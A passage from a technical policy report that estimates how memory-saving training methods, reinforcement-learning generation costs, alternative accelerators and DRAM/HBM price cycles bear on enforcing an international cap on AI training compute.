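Solid-state drives are cheaper still. According to *10Cache* (2025), ZeRO-Infinity, a successor to ZeRO-Offload, can keep both weights and optimizer state on them. However, common types of flash memory wear out after a few thousand rewrites. A 10^24 FLOP run with batches of 4 million tokens makes about 456,000 updates and would write 1.1 TB of optimizer state each time, or 500,000 TB in all. If each cell can be rewritten 3,000 times, the developer needs about 170 TB of flash, which costs $17,000 at the roughly $0.10 per GB that Yuan and colleagues list. Flash has become more expensive since, but even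 at several times that price it would be a small part of the cost of a million-dollar run. Each of the 41 servers would have to read and write about 1.6 GB per second, which a single fast drive can do.

### Recomputation and the count of FLOP

Recomputation saves more activation memory than any other method. In the 91-billion-parameter model, recomputing all activations cuts the memory they need for one sequence from 586 GB to 6 GB, but raises the operations per parameter per token from six to eight. Whether the two extra operations count toward the cap depends on how the law measures training compute.

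The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends leaving recomputed operations out of the count. It argues that they only save memory and don't make the model more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow the same rule for the thresholds in the AI Act. Scher and colleagues' draft, however, defines FLOP by the number of operations done, and its articles on training make no exception for recomputation.

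The table shows what each rule allows at a cap of 10^24, with 20 tokens per parameter and full recomputation.

| | Repeated operations left out | All operations counted |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that count, per parameter per token | 6 | 8 |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 79 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.83 trillion | 1.58 trillion |
| Operations the chips perform | 1.33 × 10^24 | 1.00 × 10^24 |
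| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 433 | 325 |

Under the Forum's rule, the developer gets the full model but pays for a third more chip time. Under the draft treaty, the developer pays no more than for an ordinary capped run but has only 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP left for actual training, so the model is smaller. According to the loss formula in the 2022 research behind the 20-token rule, the smaller model's loss would be about 0.5% higher, roughly the same penalty as Nvidia measured for 4-bit training.

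The proportions are the same at 10^25 and 10^27. A developer who recomputes everything can do a third more useful training under one rule than under the other, so negotiators would need to choose between the rules before they set the cap.

Few developers would have to accept the whole penalty. Nvidia's engineers recompute only steps that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, such as activation functions and normalization, and report that this adds less than 5% to compute. They have another reason to be selective with mixture-of-experts models, because recomputing an expert means sending its tokens between chips again. Developers can also store activations in 8-bit format or move them to server memory, neither of which repeats operations. A treaty that counts every operation would make these methods, and buying more HBM, more attractive.

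Each rule has a practical weakness. Inspectors who estimate FLOP from chip-hours and utilization will count repeated operations too, and must subtract them if the law excludes them. Scher and colleagues would require developers to hand over their training code before any run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could at least check how many operations the program repeats. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, a margin almost as large as the disputed operations. That may be accurate enough for reporting duties, but it is imprecise for enforcing a ban.

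### Accelerators without new HBM

Developers can also look for chips that get their bandwidth from something other than the latest HBM stacks. The table gives one example of each alternative.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Price | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | $1,599 at launch | research on a few cards |
| LPDDR | CPU memory of Nvidia's GH200 | 480 GB | 0.5 TB/s | $6–8 per GB | second store beside HBM |
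| SRAM | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB on the chip | 21,000 TB/s | $2–3 million per system | models trained from scratch |
| Older HBM | Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | mostly second-hand | large models trained from scratch |
| Stacked flash | SanDisk's High Bandwidth Flash | 512 GB per stack | 1.6 TB/s for reading | not public | none |

GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards, comes in chips that sit on the circuit board around the processor. They have far fewer wires than an HBM stack, but each wire carries data faster. The RTX 4090, which uses GDDR, performs 165 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, and its ridge point is about 164 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. It therefore has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than the more expensive H100.

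At 40% utilization, about 1,950 of these cards could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days. Together they have 47 TB of memory, 32 times what the weights, gradients and optimizer state need. They would cost $3.1 million at the launch price. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 325 H100s needed for the same run would cost about $10 million.

However, the cards have no NVLink, only the ordinary server connection. To stay busy, they must perform about 2,600 operations for each byte they send, compared with 1,100 for an H100. Because each card has only 24 GB of memory, the model must also be split into smaller pieces, and the cards must exchange more data. A utilization of 40% is therefore optimistic. At their rated power, the 1,950 cards would draw almost four times as much electricity as the H100s.

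LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, is slower than HBM but allows very large capacities. Nvidia's GH200 attaches 480 GB of it to a CPU, which connects to the accelerator over a link about seven times as fast as the usual one. This is the most established use of cheaper memory in training, but the LPDDR supplements HBM rather than replacing it.

In autumn 2025, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm announced accelerators without HBM and scheduled first samples or sales for 2026. Nvidia's Rubin CPX has 128 GB of GDDR7, Intel's Crescent Island has 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 GB of LPDDR per card. All three are designed for running finished models. The newest chips for training still rely on HBM, including two that Patel and Singh list as recent releases, Google's Ironwood TPU, from November 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3, which began shipping that December.

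Cerebras avoids HBM by making one processor from an entire silicon wafer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's WSE-3, which has 44 GB of SRAM spread among 900,000 small cores. The processor can read this memory at 21,000 TB per second, so it needs to do only 6 operations per byte to reach its advertised peak of 125,000 trillion FLOP/s. A separate memory unit of 1.2 to 1,200 TB holds the weights and streams them onto the wafer one layer at a time, much as in MegaTrain.

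Kundu and colleagues estimate that a Cerebras system costs $2 million to $3 million, or about $20 per trillion FLOP/s of peak speed in 16-bit format. By their figures, Nvidia's servers cost $44 per trillion FLOP/s with the H100 and $14 with the B200. The B200 reaches its peak speed only by skipping zeros, and the Cerebras system probably does too, so both would cost more per FLOP/s in ordinary training. Cerebras has trained models from scratch on an earlier version of its wafer, including Cerebras-GPT, which has 13 billion parameters. Training it took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of MIRI's cap.

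Other SRAM designs suit training less well. The first chip from Groq, which sells fast responses from trained models, has 230 MB of SRAM and no external memory. Holding 1.46 TB would take more than 6,000 of these chips.

Older HBM has the best record in training. Meta trained Llama 2 on A100s, which use HBM2E, and Patel and Singh estimate the compute for the 70-billion-parameter version at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap. About 1,030 A100s could do a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days. They have 82 TB of HBM, three times as much as the H100s needed for the same run, because each A100 does less arithmetic and the run needs more of them. Making new A100s for the run would therefore take more HBM than making new H100s. But companies have already built a great many A100s and are replacing them with newer chips, which helps a developer.

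Stacked flash puts flash dies in a package like an HBM stack. SanDisk planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026, for products in early 2027. Each stack holds more than ten times as much data as an HBM stack and can read it at a similar speed, which is useful for running a large finished model. But stacked flash is poorly suited to storing anything that training rewrites with every batch. A 10^24 FLOP training run would rewrite each weight 456,000 times, far more than a flash cell can usually withstand.

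### Saving on the links between chips

Low-communication training reduces the need for fast interconnect by having groups of chips synchronize less often. In ordinary parallel training, the groups combine their gradients after every batch. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each group train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then average the changes in their weights, apply the average to the shared model and start again from there.

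In the original experiments, eight groups that exchanged results every 500 steps matched the quality of ordinary training on small language models. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 successor, exchanges one part of the model at a time and compresses the changes to 4 bits, while the chips keep computing. It reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Another Google study that year tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that DiLoCo's disadvantage shrank as models grew.

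The company Prime Intellect used the method outside the laboratory to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with servers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of MIRI's cap.

Suppose the 325 H100s training the 91-billion-parameter model form eight groups. With ordinary training, each group sends about 320 GB after every batch, which requires a 150-gigabit-per-second connection. If the groups exchange results only every 500 batches, 10 gigabits per second is enough. Each exchange then takes a little over four minutes every 2.4 hours, or 3% of the time, even if all chips stop during it.

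DiLoCo requires more memory because groups that train separately cannot share one optimizer state. The eight groups together need 11.7 TB instead of 1.46 TB. Each group also needs a copy of the last shared weights and a running average of past changes, though these can be stored in server memory. The H100s' 26 TB would still be enough, but would leave much less room for activations. Chips inside each group still need fast links, so DiLoCo saves on the network between groups but not on NVLink.

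### Substitutes and the supply of DRAM

Most substitutes for HBM are also DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make server memory, GDDR and LPDDR on the same kinds of wafers as HBM, so a shortage of one raises the price of the others. Yuan and colleagues say server memory costs roughly a tenth as much per byte as HBM, but their table lists $5–12 per GB for server memory and about $20 for HBM.

Since then, even that gap has closed for a time. The average DRAM sold in the third quarter of 2026 cost $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per GB, slightly more than HBM at its 2026 contract price. At these prices, a developer who moves data from HBM to server memory may save little per gigabyte, or even pay more. HBM will cost about twice as much in 2027, at $31 per GB.

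This objection is weaker than it looks, because the price of memory is not a measure of how much silicon it uses. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM, so the 1,950 gaming cards need roughly 40% less DRAM silicon than the 325 H100s, even though they carry nearly twice as much memory. Offloading the optimizer state also takes only 1.1 TB of server memory, which would cost about $17,000 at $15 per GB.

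Engineering skill may be scarcer than wafers. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that short tests can catch a training recipe that fails immediately but cannot show whether a recipe will preserve accuracy over a long run. A newcomer might discover a mistake only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens, and then have to pay for the chip time again. Published code lowers this barrier. Nvidia has released its 4-bit recipe, and the code for FlashOptim and MegaTrain is online.

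A treaty could make memory a barrier again by restricting the methods that save it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow developers to use only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, and it counts optimizers and ways of dividing work among chips as methods of frontier AI development. A law-abiding late entrant could use a new memory-saving method in such a run only after the treaty's technical body approved it.

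## Whether reinforcement learning makes capped training depend on memory bandwidth

The argument that arithmetic limits capped training is based on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. That text is already complete, so the chips can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at a time. Most developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the text it learns from. It attempts each problem several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

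The model generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A hard mathematics problem can take tens of thousands of tokens, and the chips must read the weights again for each one. If generation takes up much of a capped run, memory bandwidth will affect the price of the run, even though it hardly affects pretraining.

### The arithmetic intensity of generation

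Besides the weights, the chips have to read the key-value cache. For every earlier token in a text, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. All the answers in a batch can share one reading of the weights, but each answer has its own cache. For a batch of answers that each advance by one token,

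FLOP per byte = (2 × parameters × answers) ÷ (bytes of weights + answers × bytes of cache per answer).

When the cache is small and each weight takes two bytes, this ratio roughly equals the number of answers in the batch, so a batch of about 295 would reach the H100's ridge point. In a very large batch, the cache makes up most of the traffic, and the ratio levels off at 2 × parameters ÷ bytes of cache per answer.

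The 91-billion-parameter model has 72 layers and 80 attention heads. If each group of ten heads shares keys and values, a common way to shrink the cache, each token adds about 295 KB. If answers grow to 16,000 tokens, the average unfinished answer has 8,000 tokens and a cache of 2.4 GB. As the model generates more answers at once, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic levels off at 77 FLOP per byte, about a quarter of the ridge point, so even unlimited memory capacity would leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

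In practice, memory capacity keeps the batch smaller. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and the weights take up 182 GB. The remaining 458 GB holds 194 average-sized caches, and a batch of that size gives 55 FLOP per byte. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer answers.

| Average tokens in cache | Cache per answer | Answers that fit | FLOP per byte | Utilization at full bandwidth | Utilization at 30% of full bandwidth |
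|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.6 GB | 776 | 221 | 75% | 22% |
| 8,000 | 2.4 GB | 194 | 55 | 19% | 6% |
| 32,000 | 9.4 GB | 48 | 14 | 5% | 1.4% |

The 30% comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which fitted a mathematical model of text generation to 111 test runs of Moonshot AI's large model Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, Nvidia chips reached 65% of their peak speed when arithmetic limited them, but only 30% of their peak bandwidth when memory limited them. The 30% includes time lost to communication between chips, so it may not apply to every cluster. The utilizations in the table leave out attention arithmetic, which would add about 13% to the operations in the middle row and about 50% to those in the last row.

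Newer models have much smaller caches. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, an eighth of the example model's cache. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that bandwidth limits Kimi's generation at every batch size. When a rack of 72 GB200 chips generates a thousand tokens for each request in a batch, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds, and reading the caches adds half a millisecond per request. The arithmetic takes at most half a millisecond per request.

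Companies that serve users can fill the idle arithmetic units by processing new prompts at the same time. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous requests per rack when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems provides less of this extra work because the prompts are short and the answers are long. There is more of it when an AI agent reads long files during training.

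### Measurements of generation

Larger batches raise total output but slow each answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second. With 1,536, it produced 48,929, about 61 times as many, but the speed per request fell from 161 tokens per second to 32.

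A training run has no users waiting, so it can use the larger batch. But a 16,000-token answer then takes more than eight minutes to generate, and in the simplest form of reinforcement learning the update cannot start until the longest answer is done. As the shorter answers finish, the batch shrinks and utilization falls.

Utilization also depends on how many chips share the model. Wing VC cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which a B200 running DeepSeek-R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so these speeds correspond to about 1.5% and 7% of the chip's 8-bit peak. If the token counts exclude any prompt processing, utilization was higher in both cases.

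In reinforcement learning, generation usually takes most of the time. The developers of OpenRLHF, a widely used open-source training program, put its share at about 80%. AReaL, a 2025 program from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, reduces the time chips sit idle by letting some keep generating while others update the weights. It trained up to 2.77 times as fast as programs that alternate between generating and updating. However, some answers come from slightly outdated weights, and the update has to correct for this.

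StreamRL, another 2025 system, puts generation and updates on separate clusters so a developer can choose different chips for each. This gave up to 1.33 times as much training for the same money. QeRL keeps the weights in 4-bit format and generates more than 1.5 times as fast. The tests of all three systems used models smaller than the 91-billion-parameter example.

Low precision speeds up generation by reducing the bytes read for each answer and by making room for more answers in memory. If the example model's weights and cache both used one byte per number instead of two, the eight H100s would hold 465 average answers instead of 194. Each step would still read 640 GB, so the server would produce 2.4 times as many tokens per second.

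More memory capacity can help even without more bandwidth. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 but about 50% more HBM and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 reaches up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at a 20% higher hourly cost. The extra capacity made it possible to divide the model among the chips in ways that did not fit in the older rack's memory.

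Cheaper memory can hold part of the cache, at least for agents. When an agent runs a program and waits for the result, its cache sits unused. SemiAnalysis describes systems that move such caches to server memory and solid-state drives. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which shared flash storage let a server with eight B300s produce 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour on coding sessions. Without the flash storage, 60% of the prompt processing repeated work from earlier in the same session. WEKA has an interest in the result, but the repeated work matters under a cap because a rule that counts all operations would include it.

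Speculative decoding also gets more tokens from each reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed at a fixed batch size. The main model also does arithmetic for guesses it rejects, so a developer under the same counting rule would use some of its allowance on discarded tokens.

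### What 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning costs

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their main limit, for post-training, their term for any training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. If a developer used all of it for generation at 5% utilization, it would take about 560,000 H100-hours, compared with about 700,000 for a whole 10^24 FLOP pretraining run at 40%.

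But a reinforcement learning run also includes the updates. Generation takes about two FLOP per parameter per token and an update takes six, so if every generated token goes into one update, generation uses only a quarter of the total FLOP. The chips can do the updates at high utilization because the answers are complete by then. Some methods also run the finished answers through the model again to calculate probabilities, and this step is similarly efficient.

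Developers often discard answers, for example when the model solves a problem on every attempt and so learns nothing from it. If they use only a quarter of the generated tokens for updates, generation's share of the FLOP rises to 57%. The table shows the H100-hours for a 10^23 FLOP run with updates at 40% utilization.

| Utilization while generating | All FLOP spent on generation | Every token used in an update | A quarter of tokens used |
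|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,810,000 | 755,000 | 1,640,000 |
| 5% | 560,000 | 193,000 | 351,000 |
| 20% | 140,000 | 88,000 | 110,000 |
| 40% | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |

At 5%, generation takes 73% of the chip time if the developer uses every token, and 91% if it uses only a quarter of them. The OpenRLHF developers' estimate of 80% lies between the two. If the developer uses every token, the 91-billion-parameter model could write about 137 billion tokens within the limit, or more than 8 million answers of 16,000 tokens.

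A 10^24 FLOP pretraining run followed by 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would therefore take 27 to 50% more chip time than pretraining alone, even though it uses only 10% more FLOP. DeepSeek reported a much smaller increase, with R1 and the preliminary model R1-Zero taking 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or about 5% of the chip time it had used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The effect could be larger under a cap with no separate limit on post-training, because a developer could use much more of the allowance for reinforcement learning. The next table gives the H100-hours for such a cap, again with generation at 5% utilization and everything else at 40%.

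| Use of the allowance | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on pretraining | 0.7 million | 7 million | 700 million |
| Half on reinforcement learning, every token used | 1.3 million | 13 million | 1.3 billion |
| Half on reinforcement learning, a quarter of tokens used | 2.1 million | 21 million | 2.1 billion |

The same number of FLOP can therefore take two or three times as much chip time. A developer who finds this too expensive can move some of the allowance back to pretraining, but would give up whatever abilities the extra reinforcement learning would have added.

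### Whether generated tokens count toward a cap

The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning as an example. Since the draft counts all operations, the most natural reading is that generating text within a reinforcement learning run counts too. But the definitions do not mention generated tokens, and it is less clear whether generation counts if a different model wrote the text months earlier. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act explicitly count synthetic data generation toward the Act's training compute threshold.

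If the limit didn't count compute spent on generation, it would be weaker and memory bandwidth would matter more. The developer could spend the full 10^23 FLOP on updates and generate as much text as it could afford. If it used a quarter of the generated tokens for updates, the run would take about 820,000 H100-hours, more than the 10^24 FLOP pretraining run, and generation would account for over 90% of those hours.

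Enforcement is difficult under either rule. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A separate generation cluster does much the same work as one that serves users, so inspectors would also have to find out where its output goes. Estimates based on chip-hours are unreliable too. An inspector who assumed 40% utilization for a cluster running at 5% would count eight times as many operations as the chips performed.

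The post-training limit matters most to a late entrant that starts from someone else's model. Under the draft, any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so a developer could download DeepSeek-R1 and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Most of its chip time would probably go to generation, so its costs would depend heavily on memory bandwidth. But it would avoid the 700,000 H100-hours of a capped pretraining run, and might pay less in total than a developer starting from scratch.

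### Why FLOP/s misjudges chips for generation

Eight H200s could hold 401 of the example model's average answers and produce 1.7 times as many tokens per second as eight H100s, although both chips do arithmetic at the same speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to measure such differences. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as their FLOP/s. The index expresses a chip's capacity to run models as a multiple of the GB300's.

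Epoch estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on long tasks for AI agents, according to Nexithon Technologies. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory, so none of these explains the gain alone. Faster links between chips explain part of it. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both use the same silicon.

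These figures weaken the claim that generation will keep reinforcement learning expensive. If generation ran 25 times as fast on GB300s as on H100s and updates ran 2.5 times as fast, the 193,000 H100-hour run would take about 27,000 GB300-hours, and generation's share of the time would fall from 73% to 21%. The gain would probably be smaller for short answers, which suit the H100 better. A GB300 also costs more per hour than an H100, so the cost would fall by less than the chip time.

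Capacity for such work is also growing faster than computing capacity. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Late entrants with older chips would benefit less. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that Chinese laboratories building supercomputers with H200s instead of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would pay a premium of about 50% for training and one to five times for running models, depending on the task.

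A treaty that measured chips only by FLOP/s could leave hardware well suited to generation unmonitored. Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down for the Chinese market, has only 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but 96 GB of HBM and 4 TB per second of bandwidth. The draft treaty lets groups of chips go unmonitored up to the speed of 16 H100s, which would allow 106 H20s if speed were the only test. But the draft also limits unmonitored groups to 1,280 GB of memory, so a group of 14 H20s would need monitoring.

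### Learning from existing models' answers

A late entrant may be able to avoid most of this generation by training on answers that a stronger model has already written, a method called distillation. Because the text is already complete, training on it is as efficient as pretraining. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

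Distillation also takes very little compute. If the 800,000 answers averaged 8,000 tokens, training the 91-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2,500 H100-hours. If nobody had published suitable answers, the entrant could generate them with R1 in about 2,700 H100-hours at 5% utilization.

The method works best for catching up. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But generation adds little to the cost for a late entrant that only wants to match existing models. Even two passes over the 800,000 answers would use less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

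## Whether HBM prices will fall, and what a cap would do to demand

Contracts set most HBM prices for 2027, but a compute cap could last for decades. Past DRAM booms ended in a glut and a steep fall in prices, though HBM makers argue that AI has broken this pattern. A cap would also disrupt the market, because AI accelerators use nearly all the HBM produced.

### The long-run price of DRAM

According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, or 37% a year. After 2010 it fell 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes 14 years. Aguirre puts the fall in the price of hardware performance at about 30% a year, so memory capacity was getting cheaper only half as fast as computing even before the shortage.

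The slowdown is happening because DRAM capacitors, already almost a hundred times as tall as they are wide, can hardly shrink further. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) estimates that DRAM makers only doubled the number of bits per unit of area in the last decade, compared with a hundredfold increase per decade in the industry's best years. A maker now has to process more wafers to sell more bits, so prices depend less on technical progress than they used to and more on how many factories exist.

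The shortage has since reversed the decline in memory prices. TechSpot (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that prices have risen more than 400% since the start of 2024. A fivefold rise cancels about ten years of price declines at the rate since 2010.

### How earlier booms ended

| Boom | Main source of demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Windows PCs | prices fell more than 60% |
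| 2009–2010 | smartphones and early cloud services | the contract price of a common type fell 46% by November 2010 |
| 2017–2018 | servers | revenue fell 37% in 2019 |
| 2020–2022 | PCs and servers during the pandemic | monthly revenue halved between May and July 2022 |

The first two falls are in price and come from Patel and colleagues. The last two are in revenue, which also depends on how much the makers sold. IC Insights (2022), a market researcher, gives the 2019 figure and a 42% rise in 2021. Design & Reuse's *DRAM Market Deflates, Cyclical Downturn Looms* (2022) reports that sales fell 36% in June 2022 and another 21% in July. Knight, in *Global DRAM market revenue hit 2008 lows in the fourth quarter*, reports a further 32.5% drop in the last quarter of 2022, to $12.3 billion, mainly because of lower prices. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 16 times as high as in that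 quarter.

These busts have the same cause. Demand can jump within months, but a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and bring to full production. High prices give every maker the money and the motive to build at the same time. Chip companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, just as the shortage was ending.

Once a factory is built, most of its cost has been spent, so the maker keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs. Makers also keep moving to newer processes during a slump. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung's latest process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than one from two generations earlier, so supply can grow even without new plants.

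Buyers make the swings larger. During the pandemic, many ordered two or three times what they needed to be sure of getting some, and makers could not tell real demand from panic buying. By early 2023 there were 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Earlier booms of this size usually ended within one or two years. Cutbacks after a bust then helped cause the next shortage. For example, makers cut investment sharply after the 2008 financial crisis and had too little capacity when smartphone sales grew rapidly.

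### What the makers say has changed

Samsung's memory chief, Kim Jaejune, expected significant shortages through at least 2027, and Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, thought the pressure might last until about 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*, 2026). SK Hynix has moved up the completion of its largest site by 12 years and still does not expect to meet demand (Wang, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, 2026).

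The most tangible change is in the contracts. On its June earnings call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*), Micron described five-year agreements that require customers to pay for a fixed volume whether or not they take it. The largest agreements set both a minimum and a maximum price, and even at the minimum, Micron would earn a higher gross margin than at the peak of any past cycle. Kwon (2026) reports in *AI memory remains a seller's market* that Samsung and SK Hynix have gone further in some deals, with clauses that compensate them later if market prices rise.

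Bao reports in *Micron earnings call: 75% of 2027 capacity sold* that by the end of September, Micron had 26 such agreements, worth at least $150 billion, and customers had promised $32 billion in deposits and other guarantees. The guarantees cover about a fifth of the minimum revenue. Micron plans to return the deposits in the second half of the contract term, when most of the new factories will be running, so a customer in financial trouble in 2029 would have less to lose by breaking its contract than it has today.

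The second argument is that only three large suppliers remain, down from more than 25 three decades ago, and they have learned not to overbuild. But the same three firms already dominated the market during the last two busts. Shortly before the 2022 slump, memory makers said disciplined management would prevent another one. "This downturn has proved everybody was wrong," TrendForce's Avril Wu told Fortune (2023). Micron is promising discipline again, but it plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, almost as much as in all of fiscal 2026.

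Slower DRAM scaling is a better reason to expect a long shortage. In the 1990s, makers could flood the market by shrinking their chips, but now they need new buildings, skilled construction workers and power connections. Micron expects its average cost per bit to rise, because newer types of memory are harder to make and new factories are expensive.

Costs are far below prices, however. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in September, so it spent 13 cents on production for each dollar of revenue. Its average price could fall by 80% and still exceed that cost. The 87% margin includes flash memory, and HBM's margin is lower than ordinary DRAM's, so HBM's price has less room to fall. Even so, scarcity accounts for much more of today's price than production cost does, and new factories can relieve scarcity.

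### The new factories

| Plant | Maker | Next date | Product or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | full capacity by the end of 2026 | HBM and other new DRAM |
| Yongin Y1 | SK Hynix | first cleanroom in February 2027 | about 20,000 wafers a month at first |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | shipments from mid-2027 | 300,000 square feet, with a second cleanroom of similar size to follow |
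| Idaho 1 | Micron | first wafers in mid-2027 | leading-edge DRAM |
| Idaho 2 | Micron | first wafers in late 2028 | leading-edge DRAM |
| Yongin Y2 | SK Hynix | first cleanroom in June 2029 | HBM and other new DRAM |

SK Hynix plans to have all four Yongin factories by 2033. The dates for Yongin come from Edaily, and Y1's initial output comes from Wang (2026), *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) reports that Samsung is also pushing ahead with two plants, P5 and P5 Fab 2. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and expects a site in Singapore to add to its HBM packaging capacity from the first half of 2027.

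The investment described in Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) covers both Y2 and a plant called M17, which will take about a third of the money and make flash memory rather than DRAM.

SK Hynix announced its M15X plant in April 2024 and planned to finish the building in November 2025. It expects full capacity at the end of 2026, more than two and a half years after announcing the plant. Y2 will take almost three years from the board's approval to its first cleanroom, and the investment will continue in stages until October 2031. Makers can sometimes shorten the delay. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027, and it has since moved the date up to the middle of that year.

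Because of these delays, most of the factories that makers approved at 2026 prices will reach full output in 2029 or later. Their effect on the price depends on demand then, which nobody can know now. The makers of 1995 also approved factories without knowing what demand would be when they reached full output.

### How good past forecasts were

Analysts underestimated the boom at first. In January 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reported the average analyst forecasts collected by S&P Global. These put the 2026 price of ordinary DRAM at $0.70 to $1.06, apparently per gigabit, depending on the maker. By the third quarter, DRAM of all kinds averaged $1.90.

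The analysts expected HBM prices to rise only 1% at SK Hynix, 8% at Samsung and 22% at Micron. By then, makers had committed much of their 2026 output. Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM before the end of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). The forecast may therefore have been about right for 2026, but nothing in it suggested that prices would more than double for 2027. Jishnu and Ansari also wrote that HBM earned clearly higher margins than ordinary DRAM, but within months ordinary DRAM was earning more.

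Micron's forecasts have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, Micron predicted that the market would stay tight beyond 2026 (*Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). Six months later, it expected the market to stay tight beyond 2027, with supply improving gradually in 2028. By the end of September, it expected 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than 2026. That month, TrendForce raised its HBM price forecast for 2027 because it expected a longer shortage than before (Park, 2026, *Average HBM price to jump 121% next year*). Its November figures are almost the same, with an average of $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

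Other forecasters expect the shortage to ease. The Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell predicts that the gap between supply and demand will narrow considerably in 2027 and that the market may shrink in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who worry about oversupply in 2028. For ordinary DRAM, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast quarterly price increases for 2027 that shrink from 5–10% to 0–5%. These add up to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year, which is small by recent standards.

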